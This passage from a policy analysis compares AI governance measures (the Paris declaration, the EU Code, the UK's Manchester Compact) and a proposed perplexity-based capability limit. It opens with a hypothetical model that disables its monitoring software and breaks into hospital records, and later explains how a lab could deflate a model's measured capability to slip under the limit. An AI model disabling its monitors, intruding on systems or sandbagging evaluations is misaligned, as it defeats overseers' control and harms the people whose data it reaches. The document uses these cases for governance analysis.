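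Suppose a model that OpenAI is still training disables the software that monitors it, and staff notice the same day. Under the declaration, OpenAI should be able to pause the training run. The event looks like a precursor signal, so OpenAI might tell the French or British government, but it has not promised to. Under the Code, the company would decide for itself whether the near miss was important enough to report to the AI Office.

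If the model also broke into a Rotterdam hospital's records, OpenAI would have five days under the Code to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Canadian and Japanese governments would still have no deadline to rely on, but they could cite a political text when asking for information, a small improvement on their position in June.

Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks enforcement power. The signatories also did not agree on any shared limits to risk. Bello quotes an earlier complaint from CeSIA that a safety floor each laboratory can move on its own "isn't a floor". That objection is sound, and it partly applies to the Code too, although companies under the Code have to justify their risk tiers to an office that can fine them. In Paris, companies only promised to disclose their models' known risks.

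The strongest argument for the declaration is that it covers training and internal use. Lawyers still dispute how far the AI Act applies before a model reaches the market, and the Council of Europe's treaty mostly exempts research. In Paris, two of the leading American laboratories accepted in writing that they need a way to stop a model at those stages. Nobody can check the mechanism yet, but a government could now ask to see it demonstrated, and refusing would embarrass the laboratory.

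### Industry and risk in Dublin and Brussels

Four days after the Paris meeting, the leaders of the 27 member states discussed AI in Dublin. They invited two guests, Arthur Mensch of the AI company Mistral and Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned for years that people may lose control of AI. According to Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry* (2026), the leaders talked about how Europe could build an AI industry while making sure that companies develop the technology responsibly.

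That allows almost any policy. The leaders could have jointly endorsed the Paris Declaration at the meeting, which would have added the other 24 member states, but the published signature lists do not show that they did. The meeting was a discussion and created no obligations, but it gave the Commission a sense of what national leaders will support.

The Commission then received two conflicting pieces of advice. On 16 November two of its advisory bodies, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, issued the Ethics Advice Mechanism's joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that traditional guard rails "no longer suffice" and advise against compromising existing legislation. They say regulation should change as the technology does, so that society gets better at managing new risks.

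The advisers would let low-risk applications of AI advance quickly, but would require stronger tests, human oversight and effective safeguards for systems that are highly autonomous or whose release would be hard to reverse. A very capable model with published weights would seem to belong in the second group.

The abstract of the statement covers international governance only briefly. It lists international cooperation as one part of a wider safety system, together with monitoring, independent evaluations, incident reports and learning from near misses, but does not propose an international institution. The advisers put more weight on Europe's own abilities, and want it to be able to evaluate AI independently of "the companies and non-European actors" that develop it. This would also help cooperation, because a European tester with its own experts and computers would have more to offer foreign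 partners and less need to take their results on trust. The AI Office has a small staff and does not yet have this capacity.

Two weeks later the EU's special envoy for AI industrial strategy presented a plan with a different emphasis. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports that the envoy asked for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment. The Commission can follow part of both recommendations. Faster certification for a factory robot would not weaken the testing of frontier models. Simpler rules could be a problem if they meant changing the AI Act again, because a foreign government considering copying the duties for general-purpose models would first wait to see which of them survived.

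### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

After the Paris meeting, the UK government wanted to take international AI standards to the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact. He made the case for it in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the UK Prime Minister's Office. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction, and called on all countries to agree that people must stay in control.

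The compact is to have four elements, each of which has a European counterpart:

- **Human oversight.** The AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. The Council of Europe's treaty requires oversight without stating that a human must provide it.
- **Disclosure of risks and incidents.** The Code has deadlines for this, and the Paris signatories have a general promise.
- **Independent checks.** The Code requires outside evaluators in most cases, while the Paris text lets existing practice decide.
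- **Beneficial use.** Most earlier declarations include something similar. It would matter to G20 members that want access to AI more than they want controls on it.

Britain has not yet proposed a capability threshold or a body to carry out the checks. The plan's main attraction is the forum, because the G20 includes the United States, China, India and the EU, none of which signed in Paris. But the G20 works by consensus, so any of them could block or weaken a text. The G20 based its AI principles on the OECD's, which shows that it can spread others' wording, but those principles are not binding, and the compact probably would not be either.

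The EU has good reason to support the plan. It has a seat in the G20 alongside France, Germany and Italy, and von der Leyen had already named Britain as a partner for work on testing and early warning. France and Britain agreed on much of the substance when both signed in Paris. The Commission could offer the Code's incident deadlines as a starting point for the second element, which would save the negotiators much work and give European rules a much wider reach. The EU would have to guard against people using a weaker global text to argue for loosening its own rules.

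The US government will be harder to persuade. On 19 November, before Burnham's announcement, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). This position leaves room for voluntary disclosure, and perhaps for human oversight as a principle, but the US government seems much less likely to accept independent checks of American models by anyone outside the country.

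Britain's own law weakens its case. A parliamentary committee asked in September for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order makes some sense if Britain wants its law to match what others agree. But it also means Britain will ask about 20 governments to accept independent checks while relying at home on developers to volunteer their models for testing by its AI Security Institute.

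### The laboratories' own limits

On the same day as Burnham's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Anthropic would rather pace frontier development with safety measures, according to Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI's proposal followed von der Leyen's offer in September to support industry efforts to "pace the frontier".

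A limit needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a document piece by piece and records the probability, *p*, that it assigned to each piece that really came next. For *N* pieces,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

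A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, while a better model that gives each a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. A limit on capability would therefore set a minimum perplexity, which no laboratory could go below without first demonstrating its safeguards.

This has advantages for a regulator. The tester does not have to write clever instructions or grade answers, two tasks that caused much of the disagreement in the safety institutes' joint tests. Unlike the AI Act's compute threshold, the measure would also register progress when a company found a way to train a better model with the same computing power.

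Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but raised serious objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also argued that a limit on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. That training can make an agent far better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures.

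Companies usually want high scores on tests, but a company near the limit would want to manipulate this one to make its model look worse. It could do this by making the model slightly less confident in every prediction. The perplexity would rise, but the model would still rank the same word first each time and its abilities would hardly change. Inspectors would need to examine how the model produced its probabilities and test it on texts the company had not seen.

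The AI Office could calculate the number used in the proposal for a model on the European market, using its powers to demand access. It could not do so for a model kept inside a Californian laboratory, where the limits would matter first. Governments would have to accept the company's own figure for such a model unless they had won the kind of access that Bello wanted Canada and the EU to demand.
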